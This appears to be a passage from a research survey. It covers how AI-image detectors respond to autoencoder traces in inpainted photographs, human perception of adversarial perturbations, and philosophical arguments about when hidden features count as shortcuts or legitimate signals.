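Inpainting replaces part of a photograph with generated content. The user marks the area to change with a mask, but a latent diffusion model passes the whole photograph through its autoencoder, so the pixels outside the mask change slightly too. To find out which of these changes detectors respond to, Nebioglu and colleagues copied the original pixels back everywhere outside the mask, a step they call Inpainting Exchange:

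exchanged image = mask × inpainted image + (1 − mask) × original

Here the mask is 1 in the edited area and 0 elsewhere, so the generated content is unchanged. The researchers made 30,000 sets of original, inpainted and exchanged images from four photo collections, using three inpainting models. They saved every image with the same JPEG settings. Half the edits cover no more than about 4 percent of the picture.

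The table shows how well existing detectors separated original photographs from edited ones, and what share of the edited ones they detected. Corvi2023 detects images made by diffusion models, Hive Moderation and Sightengine are commercial services, and UnivFD uses features from CLIP.

| Detector | Accuracy, inpainted | Accuracy, exchanged | Edits caught, inpainted | Edits caught, exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
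| Corvi2023 | 94.2% | 55.4% | 89.0% | 11.4% |
| DDA | 97.6% | 58.4% | 97.9% | 19.5% |
| B-Free | 97.4% | 81.1% | 97.5% | 64.9% |
| Hive Moderation | 91.4% | 54.8% | 83.4% | 10.2% |
| Sightengine | 92.6% | 55.5% | 86.2% | 12.0% |
| UnivFD | 55.2% | 55.0% | 15.9% | 15.4% |

Across the 16 systems tested, the better a system did on ordinary inpainted images, the more accuracy it lost on exchanged ones, with a rank correlation of 0.95. UnivFD lost almost no accuracy because it had barely detected inpainting in the ordinary images.

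B-Free responds to small edits, but it also depends on the background. When an edit covers a fifth of the picture or less, B-Free catches only 56 percent of the exchanged images. Nebioglu and colleagues describe this as close to chance and argue that even B-Free's 81.1 percent is misleading. But B-Free mislabels only 2 or 3 percent of real photographs, and a detector that flagged images at random at that rate would catch only 2 or 3 percent of the edits. The dependence on the background shows in the smallest edits, up to 5 percent of the picture, where B-Free's detection rate fell from 95 to 51 percent after the exchange.

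An exchanged image mixes decoded and original pixels, and this unusual mixture alone might cause a detector to misclassify it. To rule this out, the researchers varied the generated content and the background separately and recorded how often Corvi2023 classified the images as fake.

| Image | Labelled "fake" |
|---|---|
| Original photograph | 1% |
| Photograph passed through the autoencoder, with nothing generated | 91% |
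| Inpainted image with the original pixels restored inside the mask | 88% |
| Ordinary inpainted image | 89% |
| Exchanged image | 11% |
| Image inpainted by RePaint, which works directly on pixels | 10% |

Removing all the generated content lowered the rate by one point, while restoring the background lowered it by 78. The autoencoder alone accounts for 97 percent of the change in the background's spectrum, so the diffusion process contributes little. Accuracy stayed between 53 and 62 percent across seven ways of blending the seam around the edit, so the seam is not the cause. Restoring the background hurt the performance of the two commercial services much more than blur, a bright spot or JPEG compression did.

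The edited area also contains a usable trace, because it came from the same decoder. When the researchers showed Corvi2023 only that area, it was 75 percent accurate, with or without the exchange. The trace in a small area has little effect on the detector's output for the whole picture. DDA was trained to respond to the decoder, since its training data labels decoded photographs as generated. It flagged 94 percent of the decoded photographs in this study.

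Detection was also more accurate when the inpainting model changed the background more. Corvi2023's accuracy was 95.1 percent for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which changed the background most, 91.7 percent for SDXL, 88.2 percent for FLUX.1 and 54.8 percent for RePaint, which changed it least. Some widely used editing tools already keep the original background. Photoshop's Generative Fill is one of them, and Corvi2023's accuracy on its images was 58.1 percent.

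Retraining with exchanged images helped only a little. An ordinary network trained on inpainted images was 95.2 percent accurate on inpainted images and 56.7 percent accurate on exchanged ones. When it was trained on an equal mixture of both, its accuracy was 88.8 percent on inpainted images and 68.1 percent on exchanged ones, but only 57.8 percent on exchanged images from FLUX.1, a generator not used in training.

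The background changes are sometimes visible. In a test, 153 participants judged 63.8 percent of the inpainted images and 56.2 percent of the exchanged ones to be edited. The rate fell by 15.5 points for pictures of faces but only 0.6 points for indoor scenes, probably because people notice when the autoencoder distorts a face outside the mask. Participants did better than guessing on the exchanged images, although Nebioglu and colleagues describe 56.2 percent as close to guessing. Participants judged only 28.4 percent of the unaltered photographs to be edited, whereas someone who was guessing would have flagged exchanged and unaltered images equally often.

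### Spectral detectors on new generators and compressed images

Two detectors from 2026 use the shape of the spectrum in different ways. STAL, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, uses it only in training. An auxiliary network analyses the spectrum, including its tail, and training pulls the main network's features towards the auxiliary network's. The finished detector takes only the image as input. It averaged 97.0 percent on the nine benchmarks, compared with 94.2 percent for DDA with the same pretrained network. Without the part that analyses the tail, the average was 94.4 percent, so the tail accounts for most of the gain over DDA. STAL was trained on reconstructed photographs, yet it scored 97.3 percent on ADM and 96.4 percent on the StyleGAN faces.

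Fu and colleagues' detector, SlopeGuard, adds the measured slope to features from CLIP. They trained it on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ProGAN, a GAN. On AIGIBench, a benchmark with 25 sources of generated images, adding the slope raised average accuracy from 78.8 to 83.7 percent, and the full method reached 85.1 percent. It scored 93 to 94 percent on FLUX.1, Imagen 3 and Stable Diffusion 3, three newer generators not in its training data. But it scored only 45.5 percent on DALL-E 3, and 55 and 60 percent on two collections of images from online communities and social media. Other detectors with the same training data scored between 41.5 and 66.2 percent on DALL-E 3, so the slope probably did not cause SlopeGuard's low score there.

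The two detectors differ most on compressed images. STAL lost 2.4 points on one benchmark when JPEG quality dropped from 100 to 60, and 1.4 points when the researchers halved the image size. A half-size image cannot represent the upper half of the original frequencies, which includes the tail in the top 30 percent. STAL must therefore also be able to use other cues, even though the tail helped to train it.

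When Fu and colleagues compressed each test image with a probability of 50 percent, SlopeGuard's average accuracy fell from 97.5 to 73.4 percent on one benchmark and from 85.1 to 67.2 percent on AIGIBench. If its accuracy on the uncompressed images was unchanged, its accuracy on the compressed ones was about 49 percent on both benchmarks, which is no better than guessing. Fu and colleagues also report 78.2 percent on AIGIBench with blur, cropping, compression and noise combined. That figure is higher than the one for compression alone and equals the average of the four separate scores, so it is poor evidence of how the detector performs when all four are applied together.

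On the first benchmark, the same calculation gives 50 to 58 percent on compressed images for seven other detectors with the same training data. The most likely explanation is that they all learned from this data to rely on something that compression destroys or imitates. STAL learned from aligned pairs, in which compression should be much less predictive of the label. But the tests used different images and settings, so the size of the gap between the two detectors is uncertain.

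### When the trace is evidence of origin

A decoder's trace is good evidence that a file passed through a decoder of that kind. If a model generated the whole picture, the trace also shows that the picture is generated, so it is a valid feature for a detector. In edited photographs, the trace and the generated content may not coincide. A photograph that someone has only encoded and decoded carries the trace everywhere but has no generated content, while an exchanged image can contain a generated face and have almost no trace outside it. The trace is therefore a shortcut for a detector meant to find generated content in such images.

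A flag from a detector can also be much stronger evidence than the absence of one. In the exchange experiment, Corvi2023 flagged 11.4 percent of the exchanged images and about 0.5 percent of the real photographs. A flag therefore raises the odds of editing about 23-fold, while the absence of a flag lowers them by only about a tenth. But this assumes that the real photographs have never been through an autoencoder. Corvi2023 flagged 91 percent of the real photographs that had, slightly more than the 89 percent of inpainted images it flagged, so a flag on such a photograph is no evidence of editing.

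## Whether people really cannot see these features

Researchers often call a pattern imperceptible after looking at a few examples themselves. The word can mean that people don't notice the pattern, that it doesn't influence their answers, or that they can't use it to identify what an image shows. The ophthalmologists who learned to tell men's retinas from women's, for example, could already see the blood vessels but didn't know how to use them. The definition of robustness refers only to small changes in pixels, so it doesn't determine whether people can recognize non-robust features. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, nevertheless describes them as features that humans cannot recognize.

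### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, showed people images that networks had misclassified and asked them to guess the network's answer. Some were "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as familiar objects. Others were digits, photographs and 3D objects with visible alterations. Zhou and Firestone mainly reported how many participants did better than guessing. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data to find how often participants agreed with the network on average.

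| Images and choice | Participants above chance | Average agreement | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 62% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10% | 2% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16% | 11% |
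| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73% | 50% |
| 3D objects with an altered surface, two labels | 83% | 60% | 50% |

With 48 labels to choose from, a participant who matched the network on two of 48 images counted as above chance. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45 percent of blindfolded participants would have counted as above chance by this method. None of the 335 participants in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the network on half the images.

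Participants' agreement with the network also depended on which wrong labels they were offered. One of the fooling images contains a bright orange curve, and a network labels it "volcano". Dujmović and colleagues offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the alternatives because these can look similar. Over ten images with alternatives chosen this way, agreement averaged 28.5 percent, barely above the 25 percent expected from guessing. With random alternatives, it averaged 49.8 percent. Participants had probably used colours and simple shapes to rule out labels, without seeing the labelled object.

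These experiments mostly test whether people can use patterns that are clearly visible. Zhou and Firestone doubted that people could decipher tiny perturbations spread over a whole photograph, such as a well-known one that makes a network label a panda "gibbon". Such changes are often too small to alter any pixel value on a monitor. The researchers argued that people's failure to see them would reflect a limit of eyesight or the display, not a difference in how people and networks recognize objects.

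### Glimpses of perturbed photographs

Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested whether perturbations can influence people who see a photograph only briefly. They computed each perturbation against ten networks at once, each with an extra first layer that imitated the eye by blurring the image more strongly away from the centre of gaze. They let the perturbations change pixel values by up to 32/255, which they chose to be large enough to notice but too small to change what the photograph showed.

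The 38 participants sat 61 centimetres from a screen and saw each image for about 63 milliseconds, followed by a series of random patterns that cut visual processing short. They then chose between two classes, such as cat and dog. The images were 256 pixels wide and spanned 14.2 degrees of visual angle, so their finest horizontal detail was about 9 cycles per degree, well within the range people can see.

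As a control, the researchers turned each perturbation upside down before adding it. This kept the amount and texture of the change but broke its alignment with the photograph. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5 percent of images, compared with 57 to 89 percent for the upright ones.

People made more errors with the upright perturbations than with the flipped ones. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023), which presents the same experiment again, reports a 95 percent confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the difference.

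A perturbation might cause errors simply by hiding an important part of the object. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues showed participants images that belonged to neither of the two classes they could choose from. For example, participants had to label an airplane perturbed towards "dog" as either "dog" or "cat". They chose the targeted class more than half the time for all three pairs of classes, so the perturbations did more than make the photographs harder to recognize.

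The perturbations may still cause some of the extra errors by hiding details of the original image. When Veerabadran and colleagues repeated the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, the error rate was 13.5 percent with upright perturbations and 8.9 percent with flipped ones.

### Comparing pairs without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues then used smaller perturbations, of 2/255 to 16/255, and let people look for as long as they liked. Each trial showed two versions of one photograph, and participants chose the one that looked more like a named class. Because both versions had the same visible content, that content could not decide the answer. Nearly 400 people took part in each of three experiments:

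- In the first, both versions showed an object of the named class, such as a cat. One perturbation made networks more confident that it was a cat, and the other made them less confident.
- In the second, the photograph showed something else. One version had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right.
- In the third, the two perturbations aimed at different classes, such as "cat" and "truck". Some blocks of trials asked which version looked more like a cat, and others asked which looked more like a truck.

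People may have preferred a sharper image in the first design and chosen the more distorted one in the second. The third design deals with both problems because a general preference for one version would not change with the question. The 95 percent confidence interval for the share of choices in the predicted direction was 53 to 55 percent in the first experiment and 55 to 57 percent in the other two.

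Even perturbations of 2/255 had a small but reliable effect. In the third experiment, people chose the predicted version 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that was not used to create the perturbations. If people guessed whenever a perturbation had no effect on them, the perturbations determined their answers on only about 4 percent of trials.

This result shows that the perturbations influenced people's judgments, but not that people failed to notice them. In a separate test, people judged the perturbed images to be more distorted than images with flipped perturbations. A grating that varies by 2/255 above and below mid-grey has a contrast of about 1.6 percent. People can detect that contrast on a plain background at the frequencies they see best, but a detailed photograph can hide it.

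The method also favoured patterns that people might respond to. The perturbations had to keep working when the image was rotated, shifted or shrunk to as little as half its width, so they could not depend entirely on the finest detail. A perturbation computed for one network without these requirements might have no effect on people.

### Perturbations made with robust networks

Perturbations computed for adversarially trained networks have much larger effects on people. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared ordinary and adversarially trained versions of ResNet-50. Online participants saw each perturbed image, about 6 degrees of visual angle wide, for 200 milliseconds and chose among nine animal classes.

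The largest perturbations in the main comparison had a size of 30, which is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes. When an ordinary network guided the perturbation, people's answers hardly changed. When a robust network guided it, about 90 percent of their answers no longer matched the original class. Perturbations aimed at a particular class made people choose that class about 60 percent of the time, compared with 11 percent for guessing. The disruption was about the same for viewing times from 100 to 800 milliseconds, so it did not depend on people getting only a glimpse of the image.

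Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations small because two ImageNet photographs typically differ by about 130 on the same scale. Blending a photograph with one from the target class, up to the same limit of 30, had no such effect. But a perturbation of 30 spread evenly over the 150,528 values in a 224-pixel colour image is large enough to see. It changes each value by about 20/255, more than eight times the average change in the wrong-label experiments on CIFAR-10.

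The result therefore concerns which visible changes affect people's answers. A perturbation of this size from an ordinary network should be just as noticeable as visual noise, yet it barely influences their answers. Robust networks produce changes that people interpret as parts of another animal. People still respond somewhat differently from a second robust network, since they needed a perturbation roughly twice as large for the same disruption.

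### Fragments of visible features

A perturbation can look like meaningless noise even if people can see the feature it alters. Suppose part of a network responds to the texture of a dog's nose. An attacker may be able to raise the response with a faint pattern that looks nothing like a nose. The feature would then be non-robust, even though people can see the texture that makes it useful in real photographs.

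Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) argue in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many non-robust features respond to small pieces of the same meaningful patterns as robust features, rather than to separate artifacts of the data set. They call these non-robust features "entangled" with robust ones.

To test this, they trained networks on pictures with wrong labels, as Ilyas and colleagues had done, so the networks would learn mostly non-robust features. They tested these networks on pictures rebuilt to match the internal features of an adversarially trained network. If the rebuilt pictures keep only the patterns behind robust features, a network that relies on separate artifacts should do no better than guessing.

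The strictest version assigned the wrong labels by a fixed rule, which makes visible features misleading. On CIFAR-10, the network in this version scored 21.9 percent on ordinary test pictures and 11.1 to 14.3 percent on the rebuilt ones, depending on how robust the other network was. Guessing would score 10 percent. On nine groups of ImageNet animals, it scored 38.3 percent on ordinary pictures and 21.8 to 24.4 percent on rebuilt ones.

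These scores are evidence for some entanglement, but the CIFAR-10 effect is small. This interpretation also assumes that the rebuilding removed all separate fragile patterns, which nobody can guarantee. Crawford and colleagues later found that networks trained on a robust data set pick up fragile features again, which is a reason to doubt that assumption.

Transfer between networks provides a second piece of evidence. Springer and colleagues found that perturbations aimed at a particular class fooled other architectures much more often if they came from a slightly robust network than from an ordinary one. They infer that robust features are shared more widely across networks than non-robust features. This fits with Gaziv and colleagues' finding that people, too, respond much more to perturbations from robust networks.

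### Blurring the network's view

The experiments so far changed what people saw. Wolff and colleagues instead blurred the test images that a network received, which made its mistakes more like people's. Their measure, error consistency, corrects for the agreement two observers would reach by chance:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. If a person is right on 70 percent of images and a model on 80 percent, and their errors are unrelated, they should agree on 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 62 percent. If they actually agree on 75 percent, their error consistency is 0.13 / 0.38, or about 0.34.

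The table gives results on model-vs-human, where people and models sort distorted or stylized images into 16 classes. The model is OpenCLIP ViT-H-14.

| Observer | Error consistency with people | Shape bias | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, original images | 0.28 | 0.60 | 78% |
| OpenCLIP, images shrunk to 64 × 64 pixels and enlarged again | 0.35 | 0.91 | 75% |
| OpenCLIP, images blurred by 2.5 pixels | 0.37 | 0.96 | 72% |
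| OpenCLIP, learned frequency filter | 0.38 | 0.95 | 73% |
| Imagen | 0.31 | 0.99 | 71% |
| Other people | 0.43 | 0.96 | 72% |

Imagen generates images from text, but researchers can also use it to classify images. Its unusually human-like errors had suggested that learning to generate images makes a model see more like people do. Wolff and colleagues point out that Imagen shrinks its input to 64 × 64 pixels. Shrinking OpenCLIP's images to the same size raised its error consistency above Imagen's and closed most of the gap in shape bias. Input size is therefore the simpler explanation for most of Imagen's advantage, although a direct test would also need to run Imagen on larger images.

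Blur also lowered OpenCLIP's accuracy to the human level. That may be part of the explanation, but it can't be all of it, because Imagen's accuracy is also close to people's, yet its error consistency is only 0.31.

To find the best filter, Wolff and colleagues used an algorithm to adjust the strength of each frequency so that the model's errors became more like people's. The result was mainly a low-pass filter. They fitted and tested it on the same images, so its score of 0.38 is not good evidence that it beats simple blur.

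### Why the blur matches a brief glimpse

Wolff and colleagues' explanation is that blur gives the network roughly the information that reaches a person's visual cortex in 200 milliseconds. The eye acts much like a low-pass filter when an image is shown so briefly.

The researchers calculated the contrast sensitivity curve for a 200-millisecond display from an established model of human vision. The Gaussian blur that best fitted this curve over the frequencies in the benchmark's 3-degree images was about 2.5 pixels, the same blur that gave the highest error consistency. Using the curve itself as the filter gave an error consistency of 0.365, almost as high as the blur gave.

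Natural images have most of their power at low frequencies, so the fit gives those frequencies the most weight and is a weaker test of the match at high frequencies. In addition, a sensitivity curve describes the faintest gratings people can detect. Using it as a filter assumes that stronger gratings lose contrast in the same proportion, which the curve alone can't establish.

The result may not hold for longer viewing, when people would see more fine detail, move their eyes and make fewer mistakes. A larger share of their errors would come from lapses of attention or pressing the wrong button, which no filter could predict. For these reasons, Wolff and colleagues did not test longer displays.

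### Training on blurred images

Other researchers blur images during training, often inspired by human development. Babies see only coarse patterns at first, and Vogelsang and colleagues proposed in 2018 that starting with blurred vision may be useful. According to Wolff and colleagues, introducing fine detail gradually during training seems to help. A network that Lu and colleagues trained this way in 2025 reached a competitive shape bias on the model-vs-human benchmark.

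The gains in error consistency have been smaller. Wolff and colleagues report that Jang and Tong's (2024) blur-trained networks scored slightly higher than standard ones but stayed well below 0.2. They suggest that a network trained on blurred images learns to cope with blur, so it no longer makes the mistakes people make when they can't see fine detail. However, OpenCLIP scored 0.28 before any blurring, so its higher final score doesn't show that blurring at test time works better than blurring in training. A fair comparison would apply both methods to the same network.

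### Do people see only low frequencies?

In their 2019 filtering experiments, Wang, Wu and colleagues assumed that people perceive only low frequencies. This is a fair approximation for small images shown briefly. A blur of 2.5 pixels halves the contrast of gratings at about 17 cycles per image. If the image spans 3 degrees, that is about 6 cycles per degree, and sensitivity to finer patterns drops quickly in a short display. If the same image spans 12 degrees and stays on screen, 17 cycles per image is only 1.4 cycles per degree, and the blur would remove detail that people see very well.

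People may also see fine detail without relying on it to recognize objects. Subramanian and colleagues found that noise disrupts human recognition mainly within a band of frequencies one octave wide. A network that uses detail outside this band can therefore make different mistakes from a person who sees the same detail clearly.

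## What would make a hidden feature a shortcut or a legitimate signal

Whether people notice or use a pattern does not determine whether a network should rely on it. Researchers argue about that question under several names, and Steinmann, Divo and colleagues try to connect four of them in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024): shortcuts, spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's posture.

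### What the designer intended

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) sorts decision rules by the tests they pass. It illustrates this with simple pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right.

Some rules for telling stars from moons fail even on the training pictures, such as answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel. Others fit the training pictures but fail on new ones of the same kind, which is overfitting. At least three rules pass both tests: going by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons are smaller. More pictures of the same kind can't separate these three. But the location rule fails when the objects are moved, and the counting rule fails when their size changes, so both are shortcuts by Geirhos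 and colleagues' account. The simple network they trained had learned location, and it did no better than guessing once they moved the objects.

Nothing in the training pictures marks shape as the right answer. Geirhos and colleagues accept this, writing that the intended solution is "clearly in the eye of the beholder". If a fixed camera in a factory always saw stars in the same two corners, the location rule would keep working and the factory's owner would have no reason to object to it. Stripes are likewise a good cue for sorting photographs of zebras, but a poor one when the images also include cartoons.

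The intended solution also need not be the one humans use. Geirhos and colleagues note that designers of medical systems may want those systems to do better than people. A feature is therefore not a shortcut merely because people can't see it. Yet Geirhos and colleagues list nearly invisible high-frequency patterns among the shortcut features, and attribute adversarial examples at least partly to shortcut learning. The networks in the wrong-label experiments did well on ordinary pictures, so calling such patterns shortcuts depends on whether the designer cares about small perturbations. Geirhos and colleagues count these perturbations as a worst-case out-of-distribution test.

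They also recommend choosing tests that most current models do poorly on. This saves effort, but the results of these tests will overstate how often a model's features fail.

Ilyas and colleagues agree that people set the standard for which features are legitimate, and conclude that a network's use of fragile patterns is not an error. The distinction between robust and fragile patterns depends on a "human-selected notion of similarity". If people want a network to use some predictive patterns rather than others, they have to build that preference into its training.

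Researchers use several standards to judge whether a correlation is spurious. In *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, Bell and Wang (2024) examined how 287 papers justify that label. The main reasons were that the correlation fails on new data (44 percent of papers), is irrelevant to the task (36 percent), causes harm (28 percent), or is one a person would not use (18 percent). Only 4 percent relied on causation. Some papers gave more than one reason.

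All four complaints apply to one of Bell and Wang's examples. A 2018 study found that a pneumonia detector responded to a metal token that technicians place on the patient during an X-ray. Both the token's position and the rate of pneumonia differed between hospitals. The token has nothing to do with lungs, the cue may fail at a new hospital, no doctor would diagnose from it, and a wrong diagnosis could hurt someone. With subtler features, some of these complaints can apply without the others.

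### Artifacts as a third possibility

Buckner argues that the debate over the wrong-label experiments has considered only real signal and random noise, and has overlooked artifacts. Buckner uses this term for systematic, reproducible patterns that come from the interaction between an instrument and the world. A lens flare, for instance, shows where the lights in a scene were, but its appearance depends on the lens as much as on the lights. The experiments count against random noise, because the patterns predict the labels of new pictures. They don't rule out artifacts, because a pattern can predict something without being a property of it.

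In another example, Buckner describes cycling through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees regularly gave him a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance that spreads across the field of vision. The aura was a perfect sign of being in that forest on a sunny day, but it was not a feature of the forest.

Scientists discount some artifacts and use others, which they can do safely because they know how the artifacts arise. A train's horn seems to drop in pitch as the train passes, which could mislead a naive listener, but weather forecasters use the same Doppler effect to estimate speeds. The ringing that a hard filter leaves beside a sharp edge marks the edge's position but exaggerates its height. In a heart recording, the ringing might help someone time the beats, but using the exaggerated peak to calibrate a pacemaker's voltage could be a serious mistake.

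A network transforms an image many times before producing an output, so Buckner thinks some of its useful features are probably artifacts of this processing. Until researchers can explain how the features arise, trusting them is risky, but so is discarding them. Hidden features might be real properties of the images, like the contrasts in plumage that many birds see with an extra type of colour receptor and most people miss.

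The difficulty is that every feature in a network, including one that responds to ears, comes from the interaction of images with processing. Buckner concedes that "artifact" is hard to define and can depend on the purpose. For example, lens flares are part of the scene in J. J. Abrams's *Star Trek* films because the director wanted them there. The argument shows why it is useful to ask where a feature comes from, but whether the feature counts as an artifact may still depend on what someone wants it for.

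Buckner proposes sorting hidden features into kinds and identifying which network designs produce each kind, as researchers did with the checkerboards in generated images. Goh's examples are a starting point, although Buckner calls one of them, the sum of many weak features, robust, while Goh presented it as useful but not robust. Another proposal is triangulation, a method from sociology in which researchers ask the same question in several ways. A feature that appears under many learning methods is less likely to be an artifact of one of them. This works only if the methods differ in the right respects, because networks can share a fault. In the toy models of superposition, networks trained on suitably correlated inputs all developed nearly the same one.

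### Green emeralds and grue ones

Buckner connects the dispute to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman about which properties support predictions. Something is "grue" if it is green before some future time t or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two predict different colours after t. Someone who grew up with "grue" and its opposite, "bleen", could define green as "grue before t and bleen afterwards", so grue can't be ruled out just because its definition mentions a time. Goodman concluded that people prefer green only because the word is entrenched in their practice.

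W. V. Quine attributed our preference for similarities we can perceive to evolution, which shaped human senses to pick out similarities that helped our ancestors survive. This gives us some reason to trust those senses. Buckner points out that it does not rule out other starting points. Our ancestors had no need to predict how proteins fold, and Quine expected mature sciences to gradually abandon everyday similarity. A science that began from features only a network can detect might also make progress. Buckner (2021) also defends the possibility that networks' classifications of adversarial examples are correct.

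The stars and moons resemble Goodman's puzzle because "star-shaped" and "in one of these two corners" fit the training pictures equally well. They are an easier case because anyone can draw a star in a different corner today, whereas nobody can inspect an emerald after time t until t has passed. Most disputes about hidden features can also be tested now. An experiment can show when a rule fails, and people then have to decide whether that failure matters.

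Andrews (2025) argues that machine learning cannot draw conclusions from data without any theory, because every method of induction needs some conceptual assumptions. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, is more cautious than Buckner about crediting networks with concepts. Boge says instead that networks develop stand-ins, which serve some of the functions of concepts but fail in ways that concepts would not. Unlike a network that relies on a shortcut, the "Actually Smart Hans" of the title succeeds because it has found a feature that generalizes well but for which no person has a concept.

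### Five tests

These arguments suggest five tests for a hidden feature, and each has a weakness.

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from legitimate signals by whether they still predict correctly when conditions change. Bell and Wang object that no correlation survives every possible change, because some of those changes would break it. Someone therefore has to decide which changes count. For example, a test on images from another city may give a different result from a test on images from another continent.

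**A causal link to the label.** *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) explains that in statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is a coincidence or if an outside factor explains it. Such correlations can still be useful. In Bell and Wang's example, the phase of the moon affects both the brightness of the night and the range of the tides, so brightness could help predict the tides even though it doesn't cause them.

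The direction of causation also matters. A zebra has stripes because it is a zebra, but painting stripes on a horse doesn't make it one. Requiring a legitimate feature to cause the class would rule out shape as well as texture. Requiring it to affect the label a human annotator writes would rule out every feature the annotator can't perceive, even one that reliably revealed a disease. The table below uses the looser test of whether the thing the label names helps to produce the pattern.

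Li, Wang and colleagues compare four ways of learning, a form of triangulation that tests whether a pattern useful to one is also useful to the others. The weakness of this test is that a pattern can fail it and still predict the label very well.

Whether a feature is a shortcut or a legitimate signal can depend on the model's stated purpose. Bell and Wang discuss a picture from ImageNet's "tench" class in which an angler holds up the fish. The angler is irrelevant to the label "tench" but central to a description of the picture.

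Whether a hidden feature counts as a legitimate signal may depend partly on whether people can check and contest it. For example, a patient can challenge a diagnosis more easily if someone can say what it was based on. However, *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024) argues that full transparency may be too much to demand before trusting AI-based science, because conclusions from purely human science are uncertain too.

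| Feature | Survives changes? | Causal link? | Useful to other ways of learning? | Fits the purpose? | Can people check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texture frequencies in ImageNet | In new photographs, but less in paintings and cartoons | Yes, for cues such as stripes | Probably, as encoders trained without labels retain fine detail | For photographs, but not for drawings | Often, because many textures are visible |
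| Non-robust features in CIFAR-10 | In similar pictures, but not under attack | Unknown | Only a little | For ordinary accuracy, but not for security | Mostly not |
| Recorded race in X-rays | Yes, in other X-ray collections | Unknown, and probably indirect | Perhaps, as a network trained on everyday photographs also encodes it | Doubtful for diagnosis | Not the cue, but they can compare errors between groups |
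| Sex in retinal photographs | Mostly, with lower accuracy in diseased eyes | Probably, through anatomy | Unknown | For research into anatomy | In part |
| Upsampling traces | Often not, after compression or with another kind of decoder | Yes, the decoder produces them | Yes, both spectral classifiers and deep networks use them | For wholly generated images, but not for edited ones | Yes, in the spectrum |

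The sharpest disagreement concerns race in X-rays. This cue remains predictive across hospitals better than most, but the main objection is to what it is used for. A model that uses race as a stand-in for different rates of disease could be accurate on average at many hospitals and still misjudge patients who are unusual for their group. Testing at more hospitals might then make the model look safer without addressing the objection.

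Upsampling traces, by contrast, have the best understood cause of the five, but saving the file as a JPEG can defeat a detector that relies on them.

The entries in the last column can change as people learn more. The entry for retinal photographs would have been "no" before researchers identified some of the differences between men's and women's eyes, although the feature itself has not changed.

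Counting how many tests a feature passes would not be a sensible way to decide whether it is a shortcut or a legitimate signal, because the tests are not independent. The model's purpose determines which changes in conditions matter and how much people need to be able to check. A photo-sorting app can reasonably use a pattern that nobody understands if it works on its users' photographs, but a hospital has stronger reasons to find out what the pattern is. Models trained on CIFAR-10 are mostly meant to do well on a benchmark, which may be why researchers have found it so hard to agree about the dataset's non-robust features.

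### Can an explanation be both faithful and readable?

Ilyas and colleagues argue that as long as a model relies on non-robust features, no explanation of its answers can be both meaningful to people and faithful to the model. Methods that adjust an explanation until it looks sensible would hide some of the patterns the model uses. The researchers propose changing how the model is trained, not just how its answers are explained.

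One simple explanation of a classifier's answer is the gradient, the direction in which changing the input raises the score fastest. A person might expect it to point from the centre of one class towards the centre of the other. Ilyas and colleagues proved that, in their Gaussian model, adversarial training can reduce the largest possible angle between these two directions.

In the earlier example with two measurements, the class centres differ mostly in the first measurement, but the ordinary classifier gives most weight to the second. Its gradient is therefore about 79 degrees away from the line between the centres. The adversarial training described there reduces this angle to about 14 degrees. The new gradient looks like a more sensible explanation because the classifier has changed, but the original gradient was just as faithful to its own classifier.

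The conclusion is most convincing for explanations that highlight parts of a picture. Other kinds can make an invisible pattern understandable, as a plot of the spectrum does for an upsampling trace. Springer and colleagues' evidence also suggests that some non-robust features respond to fragments of visible patterns, which people might be able to describe. So the claim is too strong if "meaningful to people" includes whatever people can learn to understand with instruments and effort, though this can take considerable effort, as it did for the retinal photographs.

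A good explanation also depends on which view of hidden features is right. If the pattern is real signal, the explanation has to describe something in the images, perhaps with measurements instead of highlighted pixels. If it is a shortcut, the explanation also has to include when the pattern stops being predictive, which a map of one image can't show. If the feature is a fault of the network, there may be no corresponding pattern in the images, and the explanation would have to describe something in the network, such as the overlap between two of its internal directions.

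Some useful features may resist all of this. Boge quotes a staff member of the protein-folding game Foldit, who said that DeepMind's AlphaFold had improved predictions of protein structure without directly increasing understanding of how a protein's sequence relates to its structure. Buckner replies to this kind of worry that a good explanation provides more than a feeling of understanding. It also provides precision, accuracy, fit with existing theory and insensitivity to background conditions, and a feature that people can't grasp might do well on those. Buckner also suggests checking whether scientists can use the feature to bring about a result, such as a particular protein fold, though that test may not be possible in some sciences.

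### What writers on AI alignment have inferred

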